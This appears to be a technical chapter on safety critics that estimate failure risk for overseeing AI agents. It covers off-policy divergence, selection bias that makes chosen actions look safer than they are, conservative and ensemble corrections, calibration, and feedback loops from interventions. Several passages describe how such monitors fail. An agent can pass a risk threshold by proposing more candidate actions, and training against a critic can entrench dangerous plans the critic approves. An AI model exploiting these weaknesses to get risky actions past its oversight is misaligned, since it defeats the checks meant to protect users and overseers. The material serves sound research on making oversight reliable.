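Baird's remedy was to minimise the squared Bellman error directly, taking into account that changing w also moves the target. In the example, this multiplies w by about 0.904 at each update from A. But when the next state is random, the usual version of this method converges to a different solution. Kang recommends a version that corrects for the randomness. Even that version would still face the problem Fujimoto and colleagues found, which is that the Bellman error can be small when the value error is large.

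Gradient TD methods minimise the Bellman error that remains after the projection, using a second set of weights to estimate which direction to move. They converge for linear critics on off-policy data. Yao notes in *Baird Counterexample is Solved* (2023) that these methods do not diverge on Baird's example but are still very slow there. Van Hasselt and colleagues wrote in 2018 that such methods had mostly not been extended to nonlinear critics and that few practitioners used them.

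Emphatic TD restores the balance between states by giving more weight to updates at states that other estimates depend on. If 99% of the data are steps from A to B and 1% are steps from B to itself, each step from B gets about 9,900 times the weight of each step from A. This makes w shrink, but a few transitions then largely determine the result. Reweighting can't help if the data contain no steps from B.

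Large running weights are also a problem in other off-policy methods. *The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2025) proves stability for a class of linear methods that carry such weights along an episode, even though the noise in the updates can grow without bound.

The remaining remedy is to train on the policy's own data. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy prove that a linear critic's final error is then at most (1 − λγ)/(1 − γ) times the smallest error possible with the same features, where λ, from the previous section, sets the mix of short and long targets. With γ = 0.99, the factor is 100 for one-step targets and 1 for complete outcomes. The bound applies to average error weighted by how often the agent visits each state, so it allows large errors in rare states, which are often the dangerous ones.

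The guarantee also assumes that the policy stays fixed. In *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region*, Gordon studied two methods that change the policy as the estimates change. The weights in these methods may oscillate forever, but they stay within a bounded region.

### Why an overseer's critic is usually off-policy

Few overseers would let the current agent fail often enough to provide on-policy data, and Zhang and colleagues note that collecting data with a different policy is usually safer. The recorded failures come mostly from older models, simulations and red-team runs, in which people deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour. Dangerous situations can be far more common in all of these than in the current agent's ordinary work. The mismatch can also grow after deployment, as the agent and its tasks change.

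This conflicts with the advice for using less data. Cheng and Weare showed that starting episodes evenly from every state on the way to failure can reduce the error enormously when a table stores the estimates. When states share parameters, the same even coverage removes the guarantee of convergence. In the two-state example, taking equal numbers of steps from A and from B makes w grow by about 9% per pair of steps. An overseer could restore the guarantee for linear critics by weighting the updates to match how often the agent itself visits each state, but the states close to failure would then have almost no effect on the fit.

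Interruptions have a similar effect, although the ability to learn from episodes that an overseer stops early is one of TD's advantages. Suppose there is no discount, and the agent in B has a 1% chance per step of finishing safely. The step from A to B now multiplies w by 1.1, staying in B leaves it unchanged, and the safe finish multiplies it by 0.6. A complete episode therefore multiplies w by 0.66, but an episode that the overseer stops in B multiplies it by 1.1. If the overseer stops five of every six recorded episodes in B, w grows, and the critic's risk estimate keeps rising even though the agent never fails.

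Hoppe and Toussaint (2020), in *Qgraph-Bounded Q-Learning*, observed a related effect in small neural networks. They trained critics on every possible selection from four transitions between three states, one of which ended the episode, using ten random seeds for each selection. The estimates were nearly the same for all seeds when the data contained a route to the end of an episode. They varied much more when it didn't, and some runs produced impossible values. This gives an overseer a reason to let some of the interrupted episodes run to their end in a sandbox.

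## Why choosing low-risk actions makes the risk estimate too low

A critic's risk estimates can be right on average over all actions and still be too low for the actions an agent takes. This happens when the agent or its overseer uses the estimates to choose actions, which is the main use of most risk critics. An action can have a low estimate because it is safe or because the critic underestimates its risk, so choosing the actions with the lowest estimates favors underestimated actions as well as safe ones.

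### A critic that blocks actions

*Learning to be Safe* describes a system called SQRL, which uses a critic in this way. During pre-training, a simulated robot learns an easy version of a task in a setting where failures do no harm. It then learns a harder version during fine-tuning, when failures should be rare. The only information about safety is a signal that equals 1 when the robot has failed, for example by falling over, and 0 otherwise.

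During pre-training the robot explores widely, and the critic learns from its transitions. The loss is the squared difference described earlier, with the next estimate taken from a target network. The default settings are a discount factor of 0.7 and a risk threshold of 0.1. This discount gives distant failures very little weight. A failure that is certain to happen in seven steps has a value of 0.7⁷, or about 0.08, which is below the threshold, so the action is still allowed. Episodes of the walking task last up to 500 steps.

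In fine-tuning, the agent draws several candidate actions from its policy and discards those with a risk estimate above the threshold. It picks one of the rest at random, favouring those the policy makes more likely. If no candidate passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimate. The training objective also pushes the policy towards actions with low estimates, so the filter discards fewer candidates over time. In pre-training, the agent instead looks for candidates just below the threshold, because these are the most informative about where the boundary lies.

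In one test, an agent had to reach a goal by crossing a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by walking around them. It fell into the lava about 1% of the time while learning. A four-legged robot that had learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second fell about 5% of the time when it had to speed up to 0.4, while the same learner without a critic fell about three times as often. A robot hand turning a cube dropped it less often than with any of the other methods, though the learner without a critic turned the cube better. As expected, the agent in the lava test walked around the pits when the threshold was 0.05 and went straight between them when it was 0.2.

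SQRL comes with a guarantee that every policy used in fine-tuning has a discounted failure probability below the threshold. The proof makes four assumptions:

- The critic's estimates are exactly right for every state and action the agent has experienced.
- The pre-training data cover every state and action that occurs in fine-tuning.
- Every safe state offers an action that can lead to another safe state.
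- Any action that can lead directly to failure does so with a probability above the threshold.

At a threshold of 0.1, the last assumption rules out an action with a 5% chance of an immediate fall. The researchers say they make these assumptions for the analysis but not in the experiments. The first assumption is the most important, and even small departures from it matter when the critic is used to choose actions.

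### The lowest of several estimates

For example, a state might have ten available actions, each with a true risk of 5%. Suppose the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of two percentage points. Each estimate is right on average, but the lowest of the ten averages about 1.9%, because at least one error is usually well below zero. An agent that picks the action with the lowest estimate therefore takes a 5% risk that the critic estimates, on average, at 1.9%.

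More candidates make this worse. With two actions the expected lowest estimate is 3.9%, and with a hundred it is about zero.

The bias is small if the true risks differ by much more than the errors, because the safest action then usually has the lowest estimate. For example, two actions with risks of 5% and 15% and errors of two percentage points produce almost no bias. There is also no selection bias if the critic makes the same error for every action, since a shared error doesn't change which action looks safest. The bias is largest when the actions are about equally risky and the critic makes a different error for each.

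A threshold also favors actions whose risk is underestimated. If ten candidates each have a true risk of 12% and the threshold is 10%, each has a 16% chance of passing, so at least one passes 82% of the time. The candidates that pass have an average estimate of about 9%. With twenty candidates, at least one passes 97% of the time. An agent can therefore get an action that is too risky past the threshold just by proposing more actions.

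For rare failures, the lowest estimate is often exactly zero. Suppose ten actions each fail on average once in 1,000 tries, and someone has tried each 1,000 times. The chance that a particular action has produced no failures is 37%, but the chance that at least one of the ten has produced none is 99%.

### Overestimated reward and underestimated risk

Researchers first studied this bias in reward learning. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, cite a 1993 paper by Thrun and Schwartz. A Q-learning target contains the highest of several noisy estimates. This maximum is too high on average, so the learner expects too much reward.

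A risk critic that assumes the agent will take the safest next action uses the lowest risk estimate in its target. This is the same as using the highest value estimate, with the sign reversed. If failure gives a reward of −1 and everything else gives 0, a 5% risk of failure has a value of −0.05. In the ten-action example, the highest noisy value is −0.019 on average, which overestimates the value and therefore underestimates the risk, at 1.9%.

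Van Hasselt introduced double Q-learning in 2010 to counter this bias. If one set of estimates chooses the action and another set with independent errors evaluates it, the evaluation averages out to the true risk, which is 5% in the example. Independent errors are hard to achieve, though. In actor-critic methods, a separate network represents the policy and learns from the critic. Gao and colleagues note that this policy changes slowly, so the current critic and its delayed copy remain similar and the bias doesn't fully disappear.

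TD3, which Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger published in 2018, trains two critics and uses the lower of their reward estimates. The equivalent for risk is to use the higher risk estimate. In the ten-action example, two independent critics would raise the expected lowest estimate from 1.9% to about 3.7%, which is still below the true 5%. Critics that share some of their errors would raise it less.

An actor-critic method has the same bias even though it never calculates a minimum. When training aims to reduce risk, each update changes the policy to lower the critic's estimate. Part of that reduction comes from the critic's errors, so the estimate tends to fall further than the risk does. Gao and colleagues adapt TD3's analysis of rewards to make this argument for costs.

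### How the error reaches earlier states

*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) points out that bootstrapping can make this bias accumulate. Suppose that every action along a route has a true risk of 5%, that each estimate has a typical error of 0.1 percentage points, and that each target is the lowest of ten next estimates. Taking the lowest estimate once lowers the result by about 0.15 points. After twenty steps of bootstrapping, the bias is 3.1 points and the estimate is again 1.9%.

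These errors don't cancel, because selection biases every target downward. Unlike the divergence in the previous section, the estimates can also converge to wrong values, so there may be no rapidly growing numbers to make the problem noticeable.

Choosing the action with the lowest Monte Carlo estimate also causes the bias, but only once, when the action is chosen. A bootstrapped critic can also keep the minimum out of its targets by using the action that a fixed policy would take next. SQRL does something similar, using next actions from the unfiltered policy in its targets although the filtered policy collects the data. The researchers chose this because an untrained critic rejects most actions, including safe ones. Using the unfiltered policy keeps the filter's selection out of the targets, but some selection remains because that policy is learning to prefer actions with low estimates.

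### Measurements of cost critics

Gao and colleagues tested whether critics' estimates are too low in practice. They tested two established methods that maximise reward while keeping a total cost below a limit. The cost counts safety violations, such as entering a hazard zone, so these critics predict a discounted sum of costs rather than a probability. For various states, the researchers compared the critic's estimate with the average discounted cost over 1,000 episodes under the current policy. Both methods' critics gave estimates that were consistently and significantly too low during training in several simulated environments. The paper plots the gaps but does not list their sizes.

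Wu and colleagues made a similar comparison for an off-policy method, using averages over 100 episodes. On two example tasks, the critic severely underestimated the cost, and the agent often exceeded its cost limit. They expected off-policy data to worsen the problem, because the mismatch between the data and the current policy makes the critic's errors larger, and choosing actions with low estimated costs then favours larger underestimates.

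These errors also disrupt training. The methods in both papers maximise the reward minus λ times the cost. The weight λ rises when the estimated cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. If the limit is 25, the true cost is 30 and the critic's estimate is 20, λ falls when it should rise, and the agent becomes less careful. Wu and colleagues note that a reward critic can be useful as long as it ranks actions correctly, but a cost critic's estimates have to be accurate because training compares them with a fixed limit.

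These measurements are good evidence that the estimates are too low, but weaker evidence of why. A neural network usually starts with outputs near zero, so a critic that has not yet learned the costs will also give estimates that are too low. Wu and colleagues saw something like this on a task with sparse costs, where even estimates they had deliberately raised were not above the true values early in training. The costs in both studies were frequent enough to measure (the limit in Gao and colleagues' main experiments was 25 per episode), so neither study shows how large the bias would be for a failure that happens once in 10,000 episodes.

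### Raising the estimates on purpose

One remedy is to build in an error in the opposite direction. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, add a term to the critic's loss that raises the estimates for actions the current policy would take and lowers them for actions in the data. If a table stores the estimates, minimising this loss for a given state gives

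û(s, a) = target + α · (π(a | s) / μ(a | s) − 1),

where π(a | s) is how often the current policy takes action a in state s, μ(a | s) is how often the data contain that action there, and α sets the strength. With α = 0.01, an action that the policy takes half the time but that makes up only 5% of the data has its estimate raised by nine percentage points. An action that is equally common in both keeps its estimate. One that the policy takes less often than the data do has its estimate lowered, though never by more than one point.

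So the adjustment raises the average estimate over the policy's own actions, but the estimate for a particular action can still be too low. The size of the adjustment also doesn't depend on the true risk. If that risk is one in a million, an adjustment of even a tenth of a percentage point is a thousand times larger.

The method then filters actions much as SQRL does, but it draws up to 100 candidates and takes the one with the lowest estimate among those that pass. The threshold for a single action is

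(1 − γ) · (χ − recent failure rate),

where χ is the failure probability that the developers allow per episode. When the recent failure rate is above χ, the threshold is negative and no estimated probability can pass. The agent then takes the lowest of the 100 estimates, whatever it is. This is the kind of selection that reduced a 5% risk to an estimate of about zero in the earlier example, and it happens just when the agent has been failing too often. The inflation in the loss has to be large enough to compensate.

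Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the failure probability after each policy update is at most

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)².

Here ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, Δ is the average amount by which the critic inflates its estimates, and δ limits how much the policy can change in one update. ε is the largest average change in risk that the new policy causes in any state. With the common settings γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 1,400 times ε. If the new policy changes the average risk in one state by 0.1 percentage points, that term is 1.4, and a bound above 1 on a probability is uninformative. Canceling the term would take an average inflation of 1.4 percentage points, so the guarantee depends on inflating the estimates by much more than the changes in risk that the agent is trying to control.

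In five simulated tasks with robots and vehicles, the method cut failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, and the agents performed about as well or better. The agents still failed quite a few times when the researchers set χ to zero. The researchers attribute these failures mainly to the critic's errors early in training, and report that the failure rate fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes. Some failures are unavoidable with this approach because the critic starts with no other information about what is dangerous.

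### Using disagreement between critics

Wu and colleagues instead raise an estimate more when the critic is less certain. They train several critics on the same data from different starting weights, and use

average estimate + k × standard deviation of the estimates.

In the ten-action example, suppose the average of the critics' estimates still has a typical error of two points and the critics disagree by two points on every action. With k = 2, the formula adds four points, so the expected lowest estimate rises from 1.9% to 5.9%, slightly above the true value. With k = 0.5, which the researchers used for their full method on two tasks, it rises to only 2.9%.

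This works only if the disagreement between critics reflects their real errors. Critics trained on the same data can agree and all be wrong, especially if the data contain no failures and every critic has learned to output a number close to zero. The task with sparse costs may be a mild case of this.

The correction helped in their experiments. With k = 0, the agents exceeded the cost limit significantly more often, and on two tasks they never learned to stay within it. A larger k generally reduced costs, but too large a value also reduced the reward. The full method adds a penalty that steadies the policy near the limit. More of the new data then come from that region, the critics' estimates differ less, and the inflated estimate gradually approaches the true cost.

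Wu and colleagues also tested the method on a real advertising platform, where a program bids on behalf of 47,244 advertisers and should meet each advertiser's target for return on investment. In the fourth week, the method missed the targets 17.3% of the time, compared with 19.5% to 23.1% for four other methods. It also brought in more than twice the payments of the next best method. The policy could change only once a week, which resembles how a company might update a deployed agent.

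*RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) used an ensemble of critics to train a real one-tenth-scale off-road car. Each critic predicts a distribution of future rewards, and the car learns to maximise the average of the worst outcomes in the combined distribution. If only one critic predicts a crash, that crash can still make up much of the worst outcomes, so disagreement makes the car more cautious. The system also starts with a low speed limit and raises it as the critics become more confident. Failures during training fell by more than half, and the car ended up over 10% faster. Based on ablation tests, the researchers attribute these gains to both the ensemble objective and the speed limits. However, the critics predict rewards rather than failure probabilities.

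### Remembering unsafe states

As a remedy, Gao and colleagues store the states in which costs occurred and add an extra cost to any state that resembles them. The similarity between two states is 0.001/(d² + 0.001), where d is the distance between them after compression to fewer dimensions. The similarity is 1 for identical states and about 0.09 at a distance of 0.1. To calculate the extra cost, the method sums the similarities to the ten nearest stored states, takes the square root, rescales the result, and multiplies it by an adjustable factor. The factor rises when the critic's estimate is too low and falls when it is too high.

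With this addition the critics' bias approached zero. The agents exceeded their cost limits less often than those of the comparison methods and earned similar or better rewards. Taking the higher of two critics' estimates, as in the TD3 approach, reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. Adding a fixed cost worked less well. Constants of 3, 5 and 15 all reduced the reward, and the agent exceeded its limit more often with 5 than with 3.

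This method would be hard to use for rare catastrophes, because adjusting the factor requires knowing whether the critic's estimate is too low. Gao and colleagues approximate the true value with a Monte Carlo estimate, the sum of the costs along recent episodes. For a rare failure, that sum would almost always be zero. Any positive estimate would then look too high, and the correction would remove the extra cost. The memory also contains only dangers the agent has already met.

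Another option is to give the agent less freedom to choose. In *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) train an agent on a fixed set of recordings, using a pessimistic cost critic and a penalty for behaving differently from the recorded policy. An agent that stays close to the recordings has fewer chances to find actions that look safe only because the critic has little data about them, but also fewer chances to improve on the recorded behaviour.

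### When the estimated risk becomes too high

*Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2025) argues that conservative critics, which deliberately inflate their estimates, do so over such large regions that they no longer clearly distinguish dangerous actions from merely unfamiliar ones. An agent learns from the direction in which estimated cost falls, so an estimate that is high almost everywhere gives it little guidance.

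They tested this on a simulated car that has to reach a goal among 20 hazards, comparing each critic's map of predicted costs with the true map. The mean squared error in the map's slopes was 0.58 for an ordinary critic, 1.95 for a conservative one, and 0.10 for their own critic, which inflates estimates mainly where it is uncertain or where the predicted cost is above average. However, the conservative critic had the lowest error in the contrast between hazardous and safe areas.

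The results for finished agents are also mixed. The table gives the average cost per episode over ten runs on four car tasks. The number in brackets is the share of runs in which the agent completed the task.

| Task | Cost limit | Ordinary critic | Conservative critic | Bethell and colleagues' critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reach a goal, 9 hazards | 1 | 4.8 (100%) | 2.0 (100%) | 0.7 (100%) |
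| Reach a goal, 20 hazards | 5 | 31.2 (100%) | 27.0 (100%) | 20.3 (100%) |
| Press a button, 8 hazards | 5 | 0.0 (50%) | 7.9 (70%) | 15.9 (100%) |
| Press a button, 14 hazards | 5 | 0.0 (0%) | 14.1 (80%) | 13.6 (100%) |

On the button tasks, the ordinary critic's agents had no violations but often failed to press the button. The new critic's agents always finished, but their average cost was within the limit on only one of the four tasks. Costs varied so much between runs that most of these differences are uncertain. Bethell and colleagues report about 40% fewer violations, but only relative to an agent with no safety mechanism. On the task that figure comes from, the conservative critic had a slightly lower cost during training than theirs.

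Part of their method could also underestimate the risk of rare failures. Where the critic is most uncertain, the method creates artificial training examples by averaging the costs of the nearest well-known cases. If an untried action is dangerous but its well-known neighbours are harmless, this lowers the estimate for the dangerous action. The method limits how much each of these updates can change the critic, which reduces the error but still pushes the estimate down.

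A critic can also overestimate risk without any deliberate inflation. *Learning to be Safe* describes how this happens when the training data come from a mixture of policies, including the random and unsafe ones from early in training. In such data, reckless actions sometimes follow cautious ones, so the critic's estimate for a cautious action includes the risk from the reckless actions that came after it. For example, suppose a cautious action carries a 1% risk if the present agent continues from there, but a 40% risk if an early version does. If a quarter of the recorded continuations come from the early version, the estimate will be about 10.8%. With a threshold of 10%, the filter will block the action even though its risk with the present agent is 1%.

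SQRL reduces this problem by training its critic on a small, separate store of recent episodes from the current filtered policy. The researchers found that this improved the estimated failure probabilities in practice. But discarding old data may remove most of the recorded failures.

An agent that chooses low-risk actions is more likely to correct an estimate that is too low than one that is too high. It takes the actions whose risk it underestimates and eventually learns from their failures, but it avoids the actions whose risk it overestimates and so gets no new data about them. Underestimates are corrected sooner when failures are common. An action that fails once in 10,000 tries will usually look safe for thousands of tries, so estimates for rare catastrophes can stay wrong in either direction for a long time.

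### Training an agent against a critic

A filter compares a limited number of candidate actions in one state. Training an agent to satisfy a critic is a much larger search, because thousands of updates can adjust the agent's behaviour in every state. Training reinforces any behaviour that earns reward and has a low estimated risk, including behaviour whose estimate is low only because the critic is wrong. This can happen even if the agent has no intention of deceiving the critic.

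A critic can pass its tests before training and still fail afterwards. Suppose 10% of an agent's proposed plans are dangerous, and the critic approves 99% of the harmless plans and 1% of the dangerous ones. Only about one in 900 approved plans is then dangerous. But if the approved dangerous plans share a feature, such as an unusual way of making changes, and also complete the task more often than other plans, training on approved plans will make plans of this kind more common. In the extreme case, they become the agent's normal way of working, and the critic still approves them. The original test results don't show this because they cover only plans from before training.

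Recalibrating the critic on the trained agent's behaviour can help if enough failures are available. Developers can also apply the idea behind double Q-learning and keep a second critic, trained on separate data, that they don't use to train the agent or filter its actions. Its errors then can't affect which behaviour is selected, though it will still share any blind spots common to both data sets. This protection ends if developers use the second critic for selection. If they train ten agents that each have a true risk of 5% and release the one the second critic rates safest, its estimate for that agent will also be too low.

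## Whether stated probabilities match outcomes, and why the match decays

A critic can rank every state correctly and still get every probability wrong. In the database example, a critic that outputs the square root of each true failure probability ranks the states correctly, and so does one that outputs the square. But with a blocking threshold of 10%, the square-root critic stops the agent in the Elevated state, where the true risk is only 2%, and the squaring critic never stops it.

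| State | True u | Square-root critic | Squaring critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine | 0.0002 | 0.014 | 0.00000004 |
| Elevated | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.0004 |
| Exposed | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.04 |

The usual measure of ranking, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), doesn't distinguish between these critics because it depends only on the order of the estimates. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen case that failed had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen case that didn't.

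An overseer who reviews the fifty riskiest actions each day needs only a ranking, but will review fifty whether the agent has become safer or ten times more dangerous. Deciding whether a particular action is too risky requires a probability. If stopping the agent costs $20 of an engineer's time and a lost database costs $10,000, stopping is worthwhile when the probability of losing the database is above 0.2%. If the critic's estimates are ten times too low, the overseer will let through actions with risks of up to 2%, each with an expected loss of up to $200.

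Common training practices can distort probabilities without changing how states rank by risk. Failures are scarce, so developers often repeat them in the training data. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) resampled its data until half of the examples were unsafe. If 1% of real cases are unsafe, this multiplies the odds of failure by 99. A model that fits the resampled data perfectly will then estimate a risk of about 9% for a state whose true risk is 0.1%. A TD critic has the same problem if training replays transitions into failure more often than other transitions from the same state.

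### Calibration against the next estimate

The direct test of calibration groups cases by their estimates and counts the failures in each group. For a rare failure, this takes a very large number of finished episodes. The Bellman calibration that van der Laan and Kallus propose needs only single transitions. It also groups states by their estimates, but compares each estimate with the average training target in its group. They define it for rewards with a discount factor below 1. For risk, the equivalent condition is that, for every value p the critic gives,

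average of [c + γ · (1 − c) · û(s′)] over all states with û(s) = p is equal to p,

where c is again 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and û(s′) is 0 at a safe end. For example, after states rated 2%, the next estimates should average 2% if there is no discount.

A critic that satisfies the Bellman equation in every state passes this test, but so can one that is wrong in individual states. If two equally common states both have an estimate of 5%, and their next estimates average 2% and 8%, the errors cancel because the average across both states is still 5%. The test is feasible because it needs only one average per group, while checking the equation in every state would require a separate average for each of an enormous number of states.

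The main theorem links the test to the value error:

value error ≤ √C / (1 − γ) × (calibration error + lost information).

The errors are root-mean-square averages over the states in the data. The calibration error is the gap between the estimates and the average targets of their groups. The lost information is the error that would remain after replacing each of the critic's outputs with the best possible number for that output. It is zero for the square-root critic, because squaring its outputs gives the true probabilities. If a critic gives Elevated and Exposed the same estimate, no replacement can separate them. C measures how far the states the agent goes on to visit differ from those in the data. It is 1 if the data match the agent's long-run behaviour, and can be much larger if they don't.

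With γ = 0.99, the factor in front is at least 100. A critic that loses no information and has a calibration error of only 0.0001 could still have a value error of up to 0.01, which is fifty times the true risk in Routine. Small errors can add up over a long horizon, even after averaging within groups.

### Recalibrating without retraining

The same idea gives a way to repair a critic. The repair leaves the critic itself unchanged and only replaces the numbers it outputs:

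1. Collect transitions that the critic did not train on, and sort them into bins by the critic's estimate for the starting state.
2. Compute the target for each transition, using the current number for the next state's bin.
3. Replace the number for each bin with the average target in that bin.
4. Repeat the second and third steps with the new numbers, but keep the bins fixed, until the numbers settle.

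The table applies this to the square-root critic, with one bin per state, no discount and enough data to measure every transition probability exactly.

| | Routine | Elevated | Exposed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critic's output | 0.014 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| After one round | 0.0014 | 0.045 | 0.2 |
| After two rounds | 0.00045 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| After three rounds | 0.0002 | 0.02 | 0.2 |

If another policy produced the data, the targets need a correction. One can weight each transition by how much more often the current agent takes the recorded action than that policy did, or predict the target with a separate model. Van der Laan and Kallus use a formula that combines both, and its average is correct if either the weights or the model is correct. The weights become unstable when the agent often takes actions that are rare in the data.

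The number of bins is a compromise, because wide bins mix states with different risks and narrow ones contain too few transitions for a reliable average. Isotonic regression is an alternative that fits a curve that never falls as the original estimate rises. The researchers recommend using it once, to choose the bins, and then running the steps above.

The guaranteed bound on calibration error is too loose to verify estimates of rare failures. With a well-chosen number of bins, the bound shrinks in proportion to the cube root of (log n)/n, where n is the number of transitions. For a million transitions, this is about 0.02 times a constant that the theory doesn't specify. The true error may be much smaller, but the bound can't confirm an estimate of 0.0002.

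Van der Laan and Kallus tested recalibration on simulated problems, each with a different cause of wrong values, and repeated every test 100 times. The table gives the errors after isotonic recalibration as a fraction of the errors before it.

| Cause of the wrong values | Squared value error | Bellman calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Critic too simple, values off by a linear rescaling | 0.73 | 0.76 |
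| Training stopped after four rounds | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Rewards changed after training | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Critic too simple, values off by a curved rescaling | 0.92 | 0.54 |

In the last row, the calibration error fell by nearly half, but the value error fell by only 8%. Estimates can evidently be well calibrated without being accurate.

They also recalibrated neural critics for a simulated one-legged robot, using eleven policies and twenty random splits of the data. For well-trained critics, the recommended method cut the calibration error by 21%, but the average squared Bellman error and the error in the policies' estimated values hardly changed. Two simpler corrections, fitting a straight line and plain isotonic regression, could make calibration worse. Gains were larger for critics trained with only a tenth as many updates. All these critics predicted rewards, so the experiments don't show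 how well the method works for small failure probabilities.

### Passing the test without any failures

The test has a serious weakness when the data contain no failures, because every target is then zero for a critic that outputs zero everywhere, and that critic passes perfectly. If the data also contain no safe endings and there is no discount, a critic that outputs 0.3 everywhere passes too, since every next estimate is 0.3. Logs of an agent that runs continuously could contain neither kind of ending. These critics are the wrong solutions of the Bellman equation again, and averaging within groups does not exclude them.

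A discount or some safe endings in the data would expose a constant estimate of 0.3 as wrong. With γ = 0.99, for example, the average target would be 0.297. But neither would expose a constant estimate of zero, which is the more dangerous mistake.

Recalibrating on data without failures can make the estimates worse. With a discount factor of 0.99, the highest estimate shrinks by at least 1% each round, so repeated rounds push all the estimates towards zero. A critic that had learned realistic risks from earlier failures would lose them, even though its calibration error on the new data would be very low. The recalibration data therefore need to include failures, or at least be supplemented with trustworthy estimates for the states next to failure, which the procedure must not change.

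### When the agent or its surroundings change

A critic that is calibrated today may not be calibrated next month, because the probability of failure depends on the policy and the environment, and both can change.

An update could make the database agent run its clean-up script without a backup in five out of ten visits to Elevated, instead of one. The true risk would then rise from 0.02 to 0.1 in Elevated and from 0.0002 to 0.001 in Routine. The old critic's estimates for both would be a fifth of the true values. Its estimate for Exposed would still be correct and its ranking would still be perfect, so a test of ranking would not detect the problem.

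Bellman calibration would detect this change quickly, without waiting for a failure, because the estimates that follow states rated 2% now average 10%. In twenty visits to Elevated, the updated agent would move to Exposed about ten times, while the old agent would have done so twice. If the update instead made the script more destructive, so that it deleted records two times in five, the transitions leading up to Exposed would look the same as before, and only the outcomes in Exposed could reveal the change.

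The environment can also change while the agent stays the same. If the company introduces nightly backups that make a destructive script ten times less likely to lose any records, the critic's estimates become ten times too high in all three states. New users may bring tasks that the critic never trained on. In medicine, models that predict patients' outcomes often keep much of their ability to rank patients when doctors apply them to a new population, but their probabilities become unreliable.

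A small amount of new data can correct a critic's estimates after a simple change. In the test where rewards changed after training, van der Laan and Kallus trained the critic on a batch of 2,000 from the old environment and recalibrated it on a batch of 100 from the new one. Recalibration reduced the squared value error by 37%. But the change was ideal for the method, because every new reward was the same linear function of the old one. Updates to a real agent could make it safer in some states and more dangerous in others. If the old critic gives two such states the same estimate, recalibration can't separate them.

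### Predictions that change their own outcomes

An overseer that prevents catastrophes also removes the evidence that its critic's estimates were accurate. Suppose an overseer stops the database agent whenever the estimated risk is above 10%. The critic estimates a 20% risk in Exposed, so the agent always stops there. No script then deletes any records in Exposed, and the critic's estimate looks much too high.

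Doctors have the same problem with models that predict which patients will get worse. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh warned in 2019 that the better a model and the treatments based on it work, the sooner the model will seem to deteriorate. They added that refitting the model may not be the best response.

Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe a hypothetical model that predicts a patient with sepsis will have dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. The doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure stays up. A standard evaluation counts the prediction as a false alarm, so the most useful predictions can have the lowest measured accuracy.

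Retraining can turn this apparent error into a real one. If the database critic treats each stop as a safe ending, a TD update with a step size of 0.1 multiplies the estimate for Exposed by 0.9. After seven stops, the estimate has fallen from 20% to 9.6%, although letting a script run is as dangerous as before. The estimate is now below the threshold, so the overseer lets the next script run.

Developers can avoid this by treating the outcome of a stopped episode as unknown. The estimate for Exposed then stays at 20%, but it receives no new evidence. If it was wrong to begin with, or if the script changes, nothing in the overseer's records will correct it.

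Interventions can also make a prediction come true. In another hypothetical case from Balcarcel and colleagues, a hospital has a machine that takes over the work of the lungs, and offers it only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for patients whose lungs fail after a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get the machine, and they die. When the hospital retrains the model on the new records, the predicted chance falls to 0%. The records can't show that some of these patients might have survived with treatment, or that the machine has improved since. A software overseer could cause something similar if interrupting a script halfway corrupts the database. Failures would then be common among the interrupted episodes, and the critic's warnings would look justified.

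### Why good results after deployment can be a bad sign

In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) analyzed a simple mathematical setting with two groups of patients. A hospital that used to treat everyone or no one now uses a model to treat only the group whose predicted probability is above a threshold. They proved that a model calibrated before deployment stays calibrated afterwards only if, in each group, either the treatment policy did not change or the treatment has no effect.

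If the model was calibrated before deployment, its prediction for each group equals the group's old outcome rate. If it is still calibrated afterwards, the same prediction also equals the new rate, so deploying the model has not changed any group's outcome rate.

An overseer who compares a critic's estimates with what happened after an intervention should expect a critic that prevents failures to look miscalibrated in the cases where it led to one. Poor calibration doesn't show that the critic prevented failures, though, because its estimates may have been wrong from the start.

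The AUC can be misleading too. In van Amsterdam and colleagues' main example, which is also hypothetical, a hospital stops giving radiotherapy to cancer patients with a poor predicted survival. These patients have fast-growing tumours and benefit most from radiotherapy. Without it they die sooner, which widens the survival gap between them and the other patients and makes the model's ranking look as good as before or better. In the researchers' simulations, harmful policies sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1, even when the treatment helped patients on average.

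Under their assumptions, the direction in which the AUC changes can show whether a new policy helped or did harm, if the earlier policy is known. If nobody intervened before and the overseer now stops the high-risk cases, a falling AUC means that stopping them helped, because cases with high estimates fail less often than before. If a person previously checked every action and the critic now exempts the low-risk ones, a falling AUC means that exempting them did harm, because failures have appeared among cases with low estimates. These rules apply to two groups and a fixed earlier policy, so they are only a rough guide for a critic with many possible estimates.

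Much of the confusion comes from mixing up the risk if nobody intervenes with the risk when the overseer is in place. An overseer needs the first to decide whether to stop the agent, and the second determines how many failures will occur. A critic trained on the second could rate Exposed as safe because the overseer always stops the agent there, and using that estimate to decide whether to stop would be circular.

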